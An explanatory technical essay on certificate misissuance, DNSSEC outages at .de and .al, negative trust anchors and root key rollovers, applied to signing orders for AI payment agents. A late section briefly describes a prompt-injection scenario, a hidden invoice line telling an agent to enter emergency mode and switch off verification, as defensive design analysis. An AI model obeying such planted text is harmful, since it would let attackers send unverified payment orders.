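Fina, a Croatian agency that runs a small certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs a DNS service for millions of devices at that address, and it hadn't asked for any of the certificates. Fina also issued one for 2.2.2.2, an address in Oracle's range.

Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, explained on Fina's behalf that employees had entered the addresses by mistake while testing the live system. The certificates also listed unregistered domains, such as test1.hr, and at least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Nobody could have passed a check requiring them to prove control of a domain that didn't exist, so Fina must have skipped that check.

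Fina's published rules also allowed employees to issue test certificates from the live system, and Fina had no working linter because it had trouble setting one up. A linter could have caught the certificates that included bare names such as "test6", which the industry rules forbid. It wouldn't have flagged 1.1.1.1 itself, because that is a well-formed public address.

Fina's employees audited samples of the certificates it issued, but accidentally left out the test certificates. Even with those included, the audit might have missed the wrong certificates. Hurst mentions a rule under which auditors review roughly 3% of a CA's certificates. A random sample of that size would have had about a one in three chance of including at least one of the 13 wrong certificates (1 − 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.33).

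The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in the public logs, yet more than 18 months passed between the first one and a post about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare operates logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports three failures in how the company monitored its own names. Cloudflare's system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company had too many legitimate certificates, and too little filtering, for employees to review them all. And because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

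Two people then reported the certificates through Cloudflare's bug programme on 2 and 3 September, but Cloudflare misrouted both reports. The right team picked up the case only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list.

Even this late discovery took some luck. Most DNS software doesn't require proof that a certificate is in a log, so it could have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them. Perincic later acknowledged that Fina hadn't logged 33 valid certificates of another type.

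An attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a way to intercept traffic and a victim whose software accepted Fina's certificates. Microsoft's software did, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, though it found no evidence of misuse.

### How often CAs go wrong

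There is no good overall figure for how often CAs certify the wrong party, because a misissued certificate looks like any other until somebody objects. When the Fina case came to light, Hurst counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina CA involved, and three of them, or roughly 1.5%, were for 1.1.1.1. Fina was in the news for failing, so its rate would be a poor estimate for the large CAs, which issue nearly all certificates automatically.

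Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a database of 1,690 incidents from Mozilla's tracker between 2014 and 2025, about 140 a year. Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, reviewed 141 reports for two months, though 76 were still open and some of those may have dated from earlier. Neither count is a misissuance rate, because one report can cover a single certificate or thousands, and many reports concern missed deadlines and faulty paperwork. In the Observatory's data, such governance failures grew from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

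Wilson, who manages Mozilla's CA programme and used AI to help with the analysis, found that misissuance usually happened when a rule existed on paper but the CA hadn't fully built it into its issuing software. Most cases had nothing to do with weak cryptography or stolen keys. The missing test for IP addresses was a similar failure, and an organisation that issued keys for agents could easily make the same mistake.

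CAs are also bad at finding their own mistakes. In Hurst's data, they found only 9% of incidents themselves. Root programs, the teams at browser and operating system makers that decide which CAs their products accept, found 52%, and automated outside tools found another 14%. The company behind the database sells compliance tools, so it benefits when CAs look bad, but outsiders did report the problems with both Fina and the misused DigiCert certificates. In July 2026, a third party also noticed that HARICA, a Greek CA, had spent about a month issuing certificates that broke its own published policy, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026).

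Root programs can respond to repeated failures by distrusting a CA, which means their products stop accepting its certificates. On 30 May 2025 the Chrome team announced that it would distrust Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and NetLock in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress, but doesn't accuse either company of certifying an attacker. The Stack reports that Chunghwa misissued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted calls to revoke them.

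Chrome continued to accept certificates from the two companies if their earliest log timestamp was no later than 31 July 2025. This gave websites time to switch. The log timestamp is a better cutoff than the certificate's start date, because the CA writes the start date itself and can backdate it. Browsers distrusted another CA, WoSign, in 2016 partly for backdating certificates.

In *Exploring Browser Distrust* (Unmitigated Risk), Hurst says such decisions happen once every 1.23 years, or about every 15 months. His list gives a slightly higher rate, with 14 events in the 14 calendar years from 2011 to 2024. At least one entry is debatable, because Google revoked trust only in an intermediate certificate of ANSSI, a French government CA. Without that entry, the average is one about every 13 months. His later database lists 16 events, so "about one a year" seems a fair summary.

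Unmitigated Risk's *TOFU and the Web* counts about 89 approved CAs. If browsers distrusted one CA a year, a typical CA would have roughly a 1% chance of losing trust in any given year. But this rate reflects when browser makers withdraw trust, which can be long after the problems began. In Hurst's data, the median time from a CA's first recorded incident to its removal was 3.2 years, and browsers kept accepting its certificates in the meantime.

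Removal may also come late when a CA has said it will stop issuing public web certificates. Unmitigated Risk reports that ICP-Brasil announced this in August 2024, then issued an unauthorized certificate for google.com that November.

### What an instruction key would have to certify

A web CA can test in seconds whether an applicant controls a domain, and anyone else can repeat the test. A certificate for the manager's key would have to cover at least four facts, and no such test exists for any of them.

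| Fact | How an issuer could check it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation: the key belongs to this company | Official register and a phone call | Mergers and changes of name |
| Person: the manager holds the key | Identity document, or handing over the key in person | The manager leaves or loses the phone |
| Role: the manager may order payments | Personnel records | Promotions, reorganisations and holiday cover |
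| Limit: up to $10,000 | The finance department's rules | New budgets and temporary approvals |

Only the company knows the last two, so an outside CA would have to take its word for them. Public logs would also help less. Cloudflare could tell immediately that it hadn't requested a certificate for 1.1.1.1, but a stranger who saw a certificate that let this manager approve $100,000 wouldn't know that the limit should be $10,000.

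Roles and limits also change often. Suppose they change at random at an average rate of λ times a year, and each certificate lasts *T* years. If nobody revokes certificates early, the share that is out of date at any moment is about

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

If managers' roles or limits change once every two years on average, then λ = 0.5. With one-year certificates, about 21% would contain a wrong role or limit. With one-week certificates, about 0.5% would, but the company would have to issue 52 times as many. Software publishers change their names far less often than managers change roles, yet the industry still cut the maximum lifetime of their certificates from 39 months to 459 days in early 2026, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025).

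A better design would probably leave roles and limits out of the certificate. The certificate would tie a key to the manager, and the payment software would look up the manager's current limit in a company directory before each payment. The limit would then be as up to date as the directory. But anyone who could edit the directory could raise a limit without having access to any key, so the company would have to protect and audit the directory as carefully as it does the certificate issuer.

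### Who should issue the keys

Public CAs are most useful between strangers. If a new supplier's agent contacts the company, a public CA could confirm that the supplier exists and which key it uses. But in the web system, any accepted CA can generally certify any name. If the company copied Microsoft's list of accepted CAs, a mistake at Fina could produce a valid certificate in the name of the company's manager, even if the company had never dealt with Fina. The company would be safer accepting only one or two named CAs, and only for outside parties.

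Public CAs may not want to issue certificates to agents. Unmitigated Risk (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum was seriously discussing for the first time whether certificates that identify clients, rather than websites, should have their own rules. An agent that signs requests is a client in this sense.

**An internal issuer** suits the manager's key better. The company's IT department already knows who works in accounts, and the agent's software could accept only certificates from that issuer. But the department would lose the outside scrutiny that catches most mistakes on the web, where browser makers review issuers and strangers search their records. If internal issuers are as poor at catching their own errors as public CAs seem to be, many wrong certificates would go unnoticed until someone used one.

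The company could make up for some of this by keeping its own append-only log and alerting each manager whenever it issues a certificate in their name. Cloudflare's alerts failed partly because there were too many. A manager who gets a new key once or twice a year should notice an unexpected alert, unless it goes only to an inbox the attacker controls.

The help desk would be an obvious target. When the manager gets a new phone, someone there has to help enrol a new key. If the help desk employee can see the enrolment code, an attacker who takes over the employee's computer can see it too, as happened at DigiCert. NewMaxx recommends separating permission to view an account from permission to act on it, and requiring two people to approve anything that creates credentials. For keys that can move money, these safeguards seem worth the delay.

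**Pinning at first contact** needs no issuer. The agent's software stores the key that came with a sender's first message and rejects any other key from then on. This takes little effort and protects a long relationship well if the first message was genuine. But nobody checks that first key, so if an attacker posing as a supplier writes to the agent before the real supplier does, the software will store the attacker's key and reject the supplier's.

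Replacing a pinned key is also awkward. If the supplier loses its key and sends a new one, the agent's software can't distinguish it from an attacker's key. An employee would have to phone the supplier on a known number, as companies already should when a supplier changes its bank details. If employees get used to approving new keys without calling, an attacker could get their own key approved.

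## When signatures fail to verify: outages and bypasses

A misissued certificate makes software accept messages it should reject, but software can also reject genuine ones. That failure is harder to overlook because whatever depends on those messages stops working. In May 2026 it affected all of .de, Germany's country domain, and in July all of .al, Albania's. Both outages began with a botched key replacement, and there is no sign that an attacker caused either.

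### From the root down to example.de

Suppose the invoice agent needs the supplier's website, example.de. A validating resolver, which checks DNSSEC signatures, works down from the top of the name system. Each zone usually has a key-signing key, which signs only the zone's list of keys, and a zone-signing key, which signs everything else.

1. The resolver starts with the public key of the root zone, a trust anchor that comes with its software (and that changed in October 2026). This key verifies the root's list of keys.
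2. A key on that list verifies the root's DS record for .de, which contains a hash of .de's key-signing key.
3. The resolver fetches .de's keys, confirms that one of them matches the hash, and uses it to verify .de's list.
4. The zone-signing key on that list verifies .de's own DS record for example.de.
5. The resolver repeats step 3 for example.de and then verifies the signature on the address itself.

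If *s*(*z*) means that every check at zone *z* succeeds, then

secure(example.de) = *s*(root) ∧ *s*(.de) ∧ *s*(example.de).

The middle term is the same for every signed name directly under .de. So if .de publishes a bad signature, the owner of example.de can do nothing about it, however carefully they manage their own keys. There are about 17.9 million .de domains, according to *DNSSEC claims another registry victim* (Murphy, 2026).

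Almost any certificate authority (CA) can sign a web certificate for any name, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, so a website whose CA breaks down can switch to another. DNSSEC doesn't offer that alternative, because only the .de registry can vouch for example.de. A company that gives its agents a single root key would have the same single point of failure.

### Three keys for .de

On the evening of 5 May 2026, DENIC, the registry that runs .de, was carrying out a routine replacement of its zone-signing key. It keeps its private keys in hardware security modules, protected devices that sign data without revealing the key. According to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026), the software should have generated one key pair and loaded it into all three modules. Because of a coding error, it generated a different pair for each module and gave all three pairs the same identifying number, 33834.

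DENIC's system then published only one of the three public keys, as if all three were identical. All three modules kept signing, but resolvers could verify only the signatures from one module, about a third of the total. The share of lookups that worked may have been lower. If a lookup needed two fresh signatures from .de, and each came from a module at random, both would verify only one time in nine.

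DENIC had tested the system, and outside auditors had examined it, before it went live that April. But the test environment contained only one module, so a key for each module was the same as a key for all modules, and the fault couldn't appear. Three monitoring tools detected the bad signatures in the live zone, but DENIC didn't process their alerts correctly, and nobody intervened in time.

The outage lasted about three hours. According to DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026), it began at 21:57 German time, DENIC started sending out a corrected zone at 00:08, and service was back to normal by 01:15. Neuteboom and colleagues at Cloudflare date the first bad signatures to about half an hour before DENIC's start time. Many users noticed nothing at first, because resolvers keep copies of recent answers. Cloudflare's resolver, 1.1.1.1, kept using expired copies when it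 couldn't get a valid new answer.

A bug also made Cloudflare's resolver report that it couldn't reach .de's servers, when it had reached them and rejected their signatures. An engineer who believed the message would have looked for a network fault.

DENIC has suspended further replacements of this key while it improves its tests. It also plans to check part of the zone before publishing it and to prepare a faster way to switch to a valid backup.

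### Why unsigned domains failed too

During the outage, DENIC (2026) announced that it affected all signed .de domains, but domains that had never used DNSSEC also failed.

For each unsigned domain, .de has to supply a signed record, called NSEC3, proving that the domain has no DS record. During the outage, most of the signatures on these NSEC3 records were also invalid, so resolvers rejected unsigned domains as if somebody had stripped their signatures.

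An agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the company keeps a signed list of suppliers that don't sign their invoices, so the agent can accept unsigned PDFs only from them. If the signature on the list stops verifying, the agent has to refuse invoices from suppliers that have never owned a key.

### Five hours without .al

On 3 July 2026 the Albanian communications authority, AKEP, tried to replace the key for .al. Cloudflare (2026) reconstructed most of what followed. Jonas Dichelle (2026), the founder of a company with a .al address, posted an early public report, *Urgent*, to a mailing list for DNS operators. Dichelle reported that three large resolvers were rejecting the company's domain, although it resolved normally with DNSSEC checking switched off.

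| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 14:15 | AKEP publishes a new key and stops serving the old one. The root's DS record still contains the hash of the old key, so nothing matches it. |
| 14:48 | Dichelle asks the mailing list to alert the registry. |
| About 17:00 | AKEP removes the new key without restoring the old one. Now .al has no keys at all, while the root's record still requires one. |
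| 17:15 | Cloudflare finishes switching off validation for .al on 1.1.1.1. |
| About 19:15 | AKEP removes the DS record from the root. Resolvers now treat .al as unsigned, and its names work again. |

Before switching off validation, Cloudflare tried to contact AKEP but got no reply, partly because AKEP's contact addresses were under .al and the outage had made them unreachable. A company could easily make the same mistake, for instance if the only way to tell the IT department about failing signatures was a signed message.

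AKEP ended the outage by no longer signing .al, and the domain was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account later that month. Its names worked without errors, so there was little pressure to sign it again. Other countries have also stopped signing and been slow to resume, although not necessarily because of an outage. The Internet Society's *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow* reports that Kenya's domain went unsigned for about six months, and that Botswana's was still unsigned when the post appeared.

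### Switching the check off

In both outages, Cloudflare used a negative trust anchor or its equivalent, which makes a resolver treat a zone and everything below it as unsigned. This restores access immediately but leaves every name in the zone unprotected against forged answers. While the setting was in place, an attacker who could tamper with DNS traffic could have sent a German bank's visitors to a different server, even if the bank's signatures were valid.

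Neuteboom and colleagues considered this acceptable because the fault was public, confirmed and the same for every validating resolver. They argue that rejecting .de names had no security value by then. That goes a bit far, since attackers could also learn of the fault and take advantage of the missing checks. But on most web visits the browser also checks the site's certificate, which provides a second safeguard. An agent that relies on signatures alone would have no such protection if somebody switched off signature checking.

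The bypass also came late. For .de, it took effect nine minutes after DENIC started sending out the corrected zone, so it spared Cloudflare's users at most an hour of trouble. For .al, it took effect three hours into the outage and saved about two hours.

Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues (2015), in *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors*, set out rules for its use:

- Trained staff must first confirm that the cause is a mistake and not an attack. Software must never apply the bypass automatically.
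- They should make a reasonable attempt to reach the zone's owner, preferably beforehand.
- The bypass should cover only the broken zone and must expire by itself, normally within a week.
- The resolver should keep testing the zone, and end the bypass once validation works again.

It is hard to tell a mistake from an attack. Ebersman and colleagues suggest checking whether the failure looks the same from around the world and from all of the zone's servers, and whether the address covered by the bad signature has changed. A consistent failure with unchanged data points to a mistake, but they say no simple checklist can tell for certain. They still prefer a narrow bypass to none, because users who can't reach a site may switch to a resolver that doesn't check signatures, or the operator may stop checking them altogether.

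Until recently, people had no clear sign that an answer had been given under a bypass. Cloudflare says such an answer "looked identical to a fully validated one". This is slightly overstated, because validated answers carry a flag that these lack, but answers for ordinary unsigned domains lack it too. *Disclosure of Negative Trust Anchors in DNS Responses* (Farrokhi, Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) proposes a new code, 33, which a resolver attaches to any answer it gives while a negative trust anchor applies. Cloudflare first used it in the .al outage, when its resolver also returned code 9, which means a key is missing.

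Code 33 can also include the domain the bypass covers and roughly when the bypass should end. But the code is only for diagnosis. Client software must not process an answer differently because of it, and it is unsigned, so someone who can alter the traffic can add or remove it. An agent would need a stronger signal, because its software should behave more cautiously during a bypass.

### How often top-level domains fail

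No reliable rate exists for failures like these. The best-known list, IANIX's *Major DNSSEC Outages and Validation Failures*, includes about 220 at top-level domains between October 2009 and October 2025. Only 22 of them, four to five a year, date from 2021 or later. Some of the 220 were partial, and Madagascar's domain alone accounts for nearly 30.

IANIX is openly hostile to DNSSEC. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), written by an employee of a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, criticises IANIX's list for lacking transparency and relative numbers. Both complaints are fair, but the list also omits the January 2024 outage described in CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data*, when the Russian domain .ru was down for several hours. The recent figure of four to five a year is therefore probably too low.

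Studies of ordinary domains don't settle the matter either. In *On DNSSEC-related Outages*, Kristoff, Nguyen and colleagues followed about 24.5 million names and found expired signatures on keys at only 6,115 of them, or 0.025%. But this method would have missed the .de and .al failures, because neither was caused by an expired signature. In *Rates of HTTPS misconfiguration vs DNSSEC misconfiguration*, Thomassen (2026) also counts wrong keys and missing signatures, and estimates that 1–2% of domains using DNSSEC are misconfigured.

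How long an outage lasts seems to depend on who notices it. The signatures for Jordan's Arabic-script domain expired the day after the .de outage began, and IANIX's *xn--mgbayh7gpa (Arabic Jordan) DNSSEC Outage* (2026) recorded them as still expired 23 days later. A failure also does more damage where more people use resolvers that check signatures. The .nz domain failed for about 13 hours in May 2023, and APNIC's *DNSSEC and .nz* (2024) reports that about 84% of users in New Zealand rely on such resolvers.

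### An order the agent can't verify

Suppose the manager signs an order to pay 40 invoices, and the payment software rechecks the whole chain of trust before each payment. After the 25th payment, the IT department makes a mistake while replacing the finance department's CA key, and the manager's signature no longer verifies. DNSSEC would fail closed here. The agent's software has at least four options, and each can do harm when a task is half finished.

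**Stopping** is the safest choice against forgery, but it leaves 15 suppliers unpaid. Perhaps worse, if the agent stops between sending the 25th payment and recording it, it may pay that invoice again when somebody restarts the task. The software should therefore treat the payment and its record as one step and stop only between steps. Stopping also lets a dishonest relay halt the company's payments by changing a single character in a signed message.

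With **a queue**, the software keeps the order and tries again later. This works well for a three-hour fault but less well for a 23-day one. An employee may pay the urgent invoices by hand, so the software has to check for that before it sends anything. A queue also conflicts with the usual defence against replays, which is to reject old orders. If the limit is ten minutes, a genuine order that waits three hours will fail even after the chain is repaired, and the manager will have to sign it again.

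Resolvers reduce this kind of disruption by reusing old answers, and the payment software could do something similar. If it had verified the manager's certificate that morning, it could keep accepting orders signed with the same key until the evening. It would still check each signature, so forged orders would still be rejected. But it might miss a revocation made during the day.

**Asking a human** can help because a manager may know that the IT department has just changed a key. But the manager can't verify a signature by looking at it, and might approve the agent's summary of an order without seeing the order itself. If the approval request travels through the same broken system, it won't arrive, just as the messages to AKEP didn't. A fault high in the chain also affects every agent at once. One manager can check 15 payments by phone, but not the stalled work of 500 agents, and people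 who face hundreds of requests tend to start approving them unread.

**Proceeding with reduced powers** means that the agent continues, but takes only actions that would do little damage if the order were forged. It might read invoices and draft payments without sending them. The software would also have to block outgoing messages, because a forged order could tell the agent to email what it reads, such as the supplier list, to a stranger. If the software allows small payments, it needs to limit their total, because a cap of $500 per payment would still let an attacker take $100,000 with 200 forged orders.

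Whether to proceed depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an unverifiable order is hostile, *L* the loss from obeying a hostile one and *C* the cost of delaying a genuine one. Proceeding is cheaper on average only if

*p* · *L* < (1 − *p*) · *C*, which means *p* < *C* / (*L* + *C*).

For a payment of $4,200 with a $40 late fee, the threshold is about 0.9%. Ebersman and colleagues report that most DNSSEC failures come from misconfiguration, so *p* might start below that. But once attackers learned that the agent pays unverified orders, they would send more of them, and *p* would rise.

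For payments, the software should finish the current step, queue the rest and ask a person about anything urgent. Drafting and reading can continue, as long as nothing leaves the company. The agent could also treat orders to stop differently from orders to act. If the manager writes "don't pay invoice 4471, it's a fraud" and the signature fails, software that ignores every unverifiable message will send the money. It does little harm to hold the payment until somebody has checked. An attacker could abuse this rule to delay payments, but not to steal them.

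### The bypass as a way in

If payments stay blocked for long, someone will want to switch the check off. An attacker who controls a relay but can't forge the manager's signature could corrupt every signed message until complaints lead the IT department to allow unsigned orders, and then send their own. The test that Ebersman and colleagues suggest would help detect this. If messages fail to verify through one relay but verify when they arrive by another route, the problem is probably the relay rather than the keys.

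The attacker could also phone the help desk, pose as a manager with an overdue payment, and ask for a bypass, so a bypass should need two people's approval, as a new key should. The agent should have no tool for turning on the bypass. Otherwise, the attacker could use a hidden line in an invoice to tell the agent that verification is down and that it should enter emergency mode.

A company can also use a much narrower bypass than Cloudflare could. In DNSSEC, an operator can switch off validation for a zone but install a trusted key for a name below it, so checking resumes there. This would be impractical for the millions of names under .de, but a company has only a few managers who order payments. If the chain breaks above the managers' keys, the IT department can temporarily install each manager's public key as a trust anchor, using a copy it stored safely beforehand. The software would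 then still reject forged orders. It would be sensible for the bypass to expire after an hour, the default for negative trust anchors in the DNS server software BIND, and for each extension to need fresh approval.

The record of a bypass should name who requested it and who approved it, and include the evidence that the failure was a mistake. It should also list the keys and agents covered, the planned and actual end times, and every action the agents took, with the original message and the exact reason it failed to verify. The software should sign this record with a key outside the broken chain and store it where neither the agents nor the people who approved the bypass can edit it.

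Once verification works again, the software should recheck every message it accepted during the outage. If only a link higher in the chain had broken, as with .al, the genuine orders will now verify, and any that still fail need investigating. If the signatures came from the wrong key, as with .de, they will never verify, and the managers will have to review those orders and re-sign the genuine ones.

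## Replacing keys and algorithms

The .de and .al outages both began with a key replacement, but a company that signs instructions to its agents also takes a risk if it rarely replaces its keys. The longer a key stays in service, the more time attackers have to break or steal it, and the less practice staff get at changing it. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), by the network researcher Geoff Huston, recommends replacing DNSSEC keys regularly, partly for the practice. It gives no ideal interval, but says a week is probably too short and 25 years is unwise.

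### The order of the steps

Engineers call a planned replacement a key rollover. A safe one has four steps:

1. The signer publishes the new public key in a message that the old key signs.
2. The signer waits while verifiers learn the new key, and keeps signing with the old one.
3. The signer switches to the new key. The old public key stays available, because messages that depend on it are still in circulation.
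4. The signer retires the old key, and verifiers stop accepting it.

Let *D* be the time the slowest verifier takes to learn a new key, and *S* the longest time for which anyone still needs an old signature. No genuine message fails if

*t*(switch) − *t*(publish) ≥ *D* and *t*(retire) − *t*(switch) ≥ *S*.

The Albanian registry allowed no time for either wait, because it published the new key for .al and stopped serving the old one together.

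For an ordinary zone, *D* is short. The zone above authenticates the new key, and resolvers fetch that key once their stored copy of the old key list expires. APNIC advises waiting at least that long, plus some margin because resolvers don't always follow the storage times they are given. The root has no zone above it, so every validating resolver holds its own copy of the root's public key as a trust anchor, and nobody has a list of these resolvers.

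### How a resolver learns a new root key

Most resolvers update this copy automatically. When a resolver finds a new key in the root's key list, and the current key has signed the list, it starts a timer. If the new key is still listed after 30 days, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors.

The 30-day wait gives the owner of the root key time to notice if it has been stolen and revoke it. Someone who stole the current key could sign a list containing a key of their own. A resolver that accepted new keys immediately would then trust the thief's key even after the owner had replaced the stolen one.

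The method assumes that the resolver sees the new key over a month or more and can save it. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) tells administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the directory where it keeps its keys. Agent software often can't keep a saved key, because it tends to run in containers, which start from a fixed image and discard any changes when they stop. A container that runs for an hour stops long before the waiting period ends, and if its image holds only the old key, it starts with only that key every time. Such software has to get new keys through updates to the image. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) gave a similar warning before the latest root rollover, saying that most people would never notice it unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

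### Two replacements of the root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, has replaced the root's key-signing key twice. Most of the dates below come from *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root.

| Step | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the new key | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Publish it in the root zone | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
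| Resolvers begin to trust it | August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| Switch signing | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| Revoke the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Remove it from the zone | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

ICANN postponed the first switch because of new data from resolvers, some of which had begun to report to the root servers which root keys they trusted. BIND, a popular resolver program, had added this feature in mid-2016, according to Verisign, which runs two of the root servers (CircleID, 2017). By September 2017, some 6–8% of the reporting resolvers reported trusting the old key but not the new one, according to APNIC Labs (2018). If those reports were right, many users would have lost access to the internet on the day of the switch.

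Wessels and Arends describe the reports as noisy. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. ICANN used the extra year to contact software developers who had forgotten to include the new key, and operators whose resolvers didn't seem to have it.

The reports never became a good measure of readiness. The share of apparently unready resolvers climbed to 20%, then dropped to 5% two days before the switch. At the end of October 2018, APNIC Labs still found about 4% of sources reporting that they didn't trust the new key. By then, a validating resolver without that key could not have answered any query, so most of those reports must have been misleading.

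APNIC Labs measured the actual damage with online advertisements that ran small DNS tests on users' devices. People whose resolver has stopped working see no advertisements, so a sudden drop in a network's count suggests an outage. In 35 networks, the number of users behind validating resolvers fell by at least a third around the switch. These networks served about 0.5% of all users and lost roughly 46% of them, or 0.24% of all users. ICANN's design team had recommended reversing the change if it was still harming at least 0.5% of users after 72 hours.

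The true figure may well be lower than 0.24%. The list of 35 includes a network run by Google in India, and Google is unlikely to have missed the new key. Advertisement counts also vary from day to day for other reasons. But at least one case looks real, because the Irish provider EIR had a publicly reported DNS failure and its count fell by more than half on 13 October. Three of the 35 networks, in Puerto Rico, Tunisia and India, seem to have recovered by turning DNSSEC validation off, and hadn't turned it back on by 17 October. Their customers may have noticed nothing. A company that replaced its agents' keys would miss this kind of failure if it counted only complaints, so it should also count how many agents still check signatures.

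### October 2026

Before the second switch, the two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one. APNIC tested users instead, and in April 2026 slightly under half of the users whose resolvers supported the test seemed to be using resolvers that had the new key.

Huston called his own result improbable and explained how the test could mislead. The test relies on a resolver returning an error if it lacks a certain key. But a device that gets an error from one resolver usually tries another, so the answer may come from a different resolver. Adding another question to the test changed the results again.

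The switch went ahead at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the switch was complete as planned. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was assessing them.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two problems from user forums. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. These are individual reports, but automatic updating is likely to miss devices like the router, because their list of keys comes with the firmware.

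A key's retirement doesn't reach every resolver either. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still hold the root key that ICANN revoked in 2019. Such a resolver would accept signatures from anyone who had the old private key, so it helps to destroy that key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the outgoing private key for 29 April 2027 and the generation of the next key for the following day. In future, IANA wants to replace the key every three years and publish each new one about two years before it is needed. Most resolvers would then already trust the new key if something happened to the current one.

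### Certificates that run out

A key that still works can become useless because its certificate has expired. Under rules that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in 2025, web certificates issued since March 2026 may last at most 200 days, down from 398. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029, so certificates will have to be renewed more often, and each renewal can go wrong.

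Suppose a company has 500 certificates, and one renewal in 1,000 fails without anyone noticing. With 398-day certificates, it can expect one to expire unexpectedly about every two years. With 47-day certificates, it would have to make nearly 3,900 renewals a year and, at the same failure rate, could expect about four unexpected expiries. The failure rate should fall, though, because the company would have to automate that many renewals, and staff have more chances to find faults in a program that runs constantly.

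In May 2019, an expired certificate caused a well-documented outage in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, signs every add-on it approves. The chain of trust runs from a root key in Firefox through an intermediate certificate to the add-on's own certificate. The intermediate certificate expired early on 4 May. Firefox checked installed add-ons about once a day, so most add-ons, including ad blockers and password managers, stopped working for more and more users over the following hours.

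Mozilla's review found that the team in charge of signing knew the intermediate certificate was about to expire, but thought Firefox would ignore the expiry date. Mozilla had turned off the date check for the add-ons' own certificates in an earlier incident, and the team wrongly believed that this covered the intermediate certificate too. Nobody had tested the browser with its clock set to a future date, which would have exposed the problem.

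Mozilla replaced the expired intermediate certificate with a new one for the same key, so existing signatures verified again once Firefox had the new certificate. Mozilla sent it to browsers through a system designed for experiments, which some users had turned off. A company would likewise need a way to send its agents new certificates that doesn't depend on the expired one.

If agents' certificates lasted only a week, there would be little time to repair a broken renewal service. An agent that renews when a third of the week remains has 56 hours to retry before its certificate expires. If the service broke at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the first agents would stop at 2 a.m. on Monday, before anyone was at work.

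### Signatures that outlast their certificates

Software publishers have a way around expiry, because customers may install a program years after its release. The publisher's software sends a hash of the signature σ to a timestamp service, which adds the time *t* and signs both with its own key *sk*′:

τ = Sign(*sk*′, *H*(σ) ‖ *t*).

The publisher ships τ with the program. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that *t* falls between the dates on the publisher's certificate. It can then accept the program even after the certificate expires, because the certificate was valid when the publisher signed. The time must come from an outside service because a thief with an expired key could otherwise write an earlier date. If Firefox had checked add-ons this way, they would probably have kept working after the expiry.

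Timestamps would also suit a stored system prompt. Suppose the company signs the invoice agent's standing instructions in January with a certificate that expires in March, and the agent still needs the same instructions in June. With a timestamp, the company wouldn't have to re-sign every stored prompt each time a certificate expires.

A timestamp also keeps old versions valid. If last year's standing instructions let the agent pay up to $50,000 and this year's allow only $10,000, an attacker who could write to the agent's storage might restore last year's text, and its signature and timestamp would both verify. The signed text therefore needs a version number, and the agent's software needs a fresh signed statement of which version is current.

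A one-off order such as "Pay invoice 4471", by contrast, should work once, within minutes or hours, and expire long before the manager's certificate does. Letting it outlive the certificate would only give an attacker more time to replay it. The company could still timestamp the order for its records, so that an auditor could confirm years later that the manager's key was valid when the agent paid. The payment software should ignore that timestamp when deciding whether an old order may still go ahead.

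### Changing the algorithm

Replacing a key is easier when the new key uses the same algorithm, because with a new algorithm verifiers may need new code as well as a new key. The DNS root has used RSA since 2010, and ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) confirms a plan to move it to ECDSA, which has shorter keys and signatures. The work starts in the second quarter of 2027. The root will carry key-signing keys for both algorithms for about two years, because some operators install trust anchors by hand and may take months or years.

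The plan is to publish ECDSA signatures a full quarter before the ECDSA keys, because resolvers store copies of records. If the signatures and keys appeared together, a resolver could fetch the new keys while it still held older records that had only RSA signatures. Strict software would reject those records for lacking an ECDSA signature. ICANN can also extend this stage or back out of it if resolvers mishandle the new signatures.

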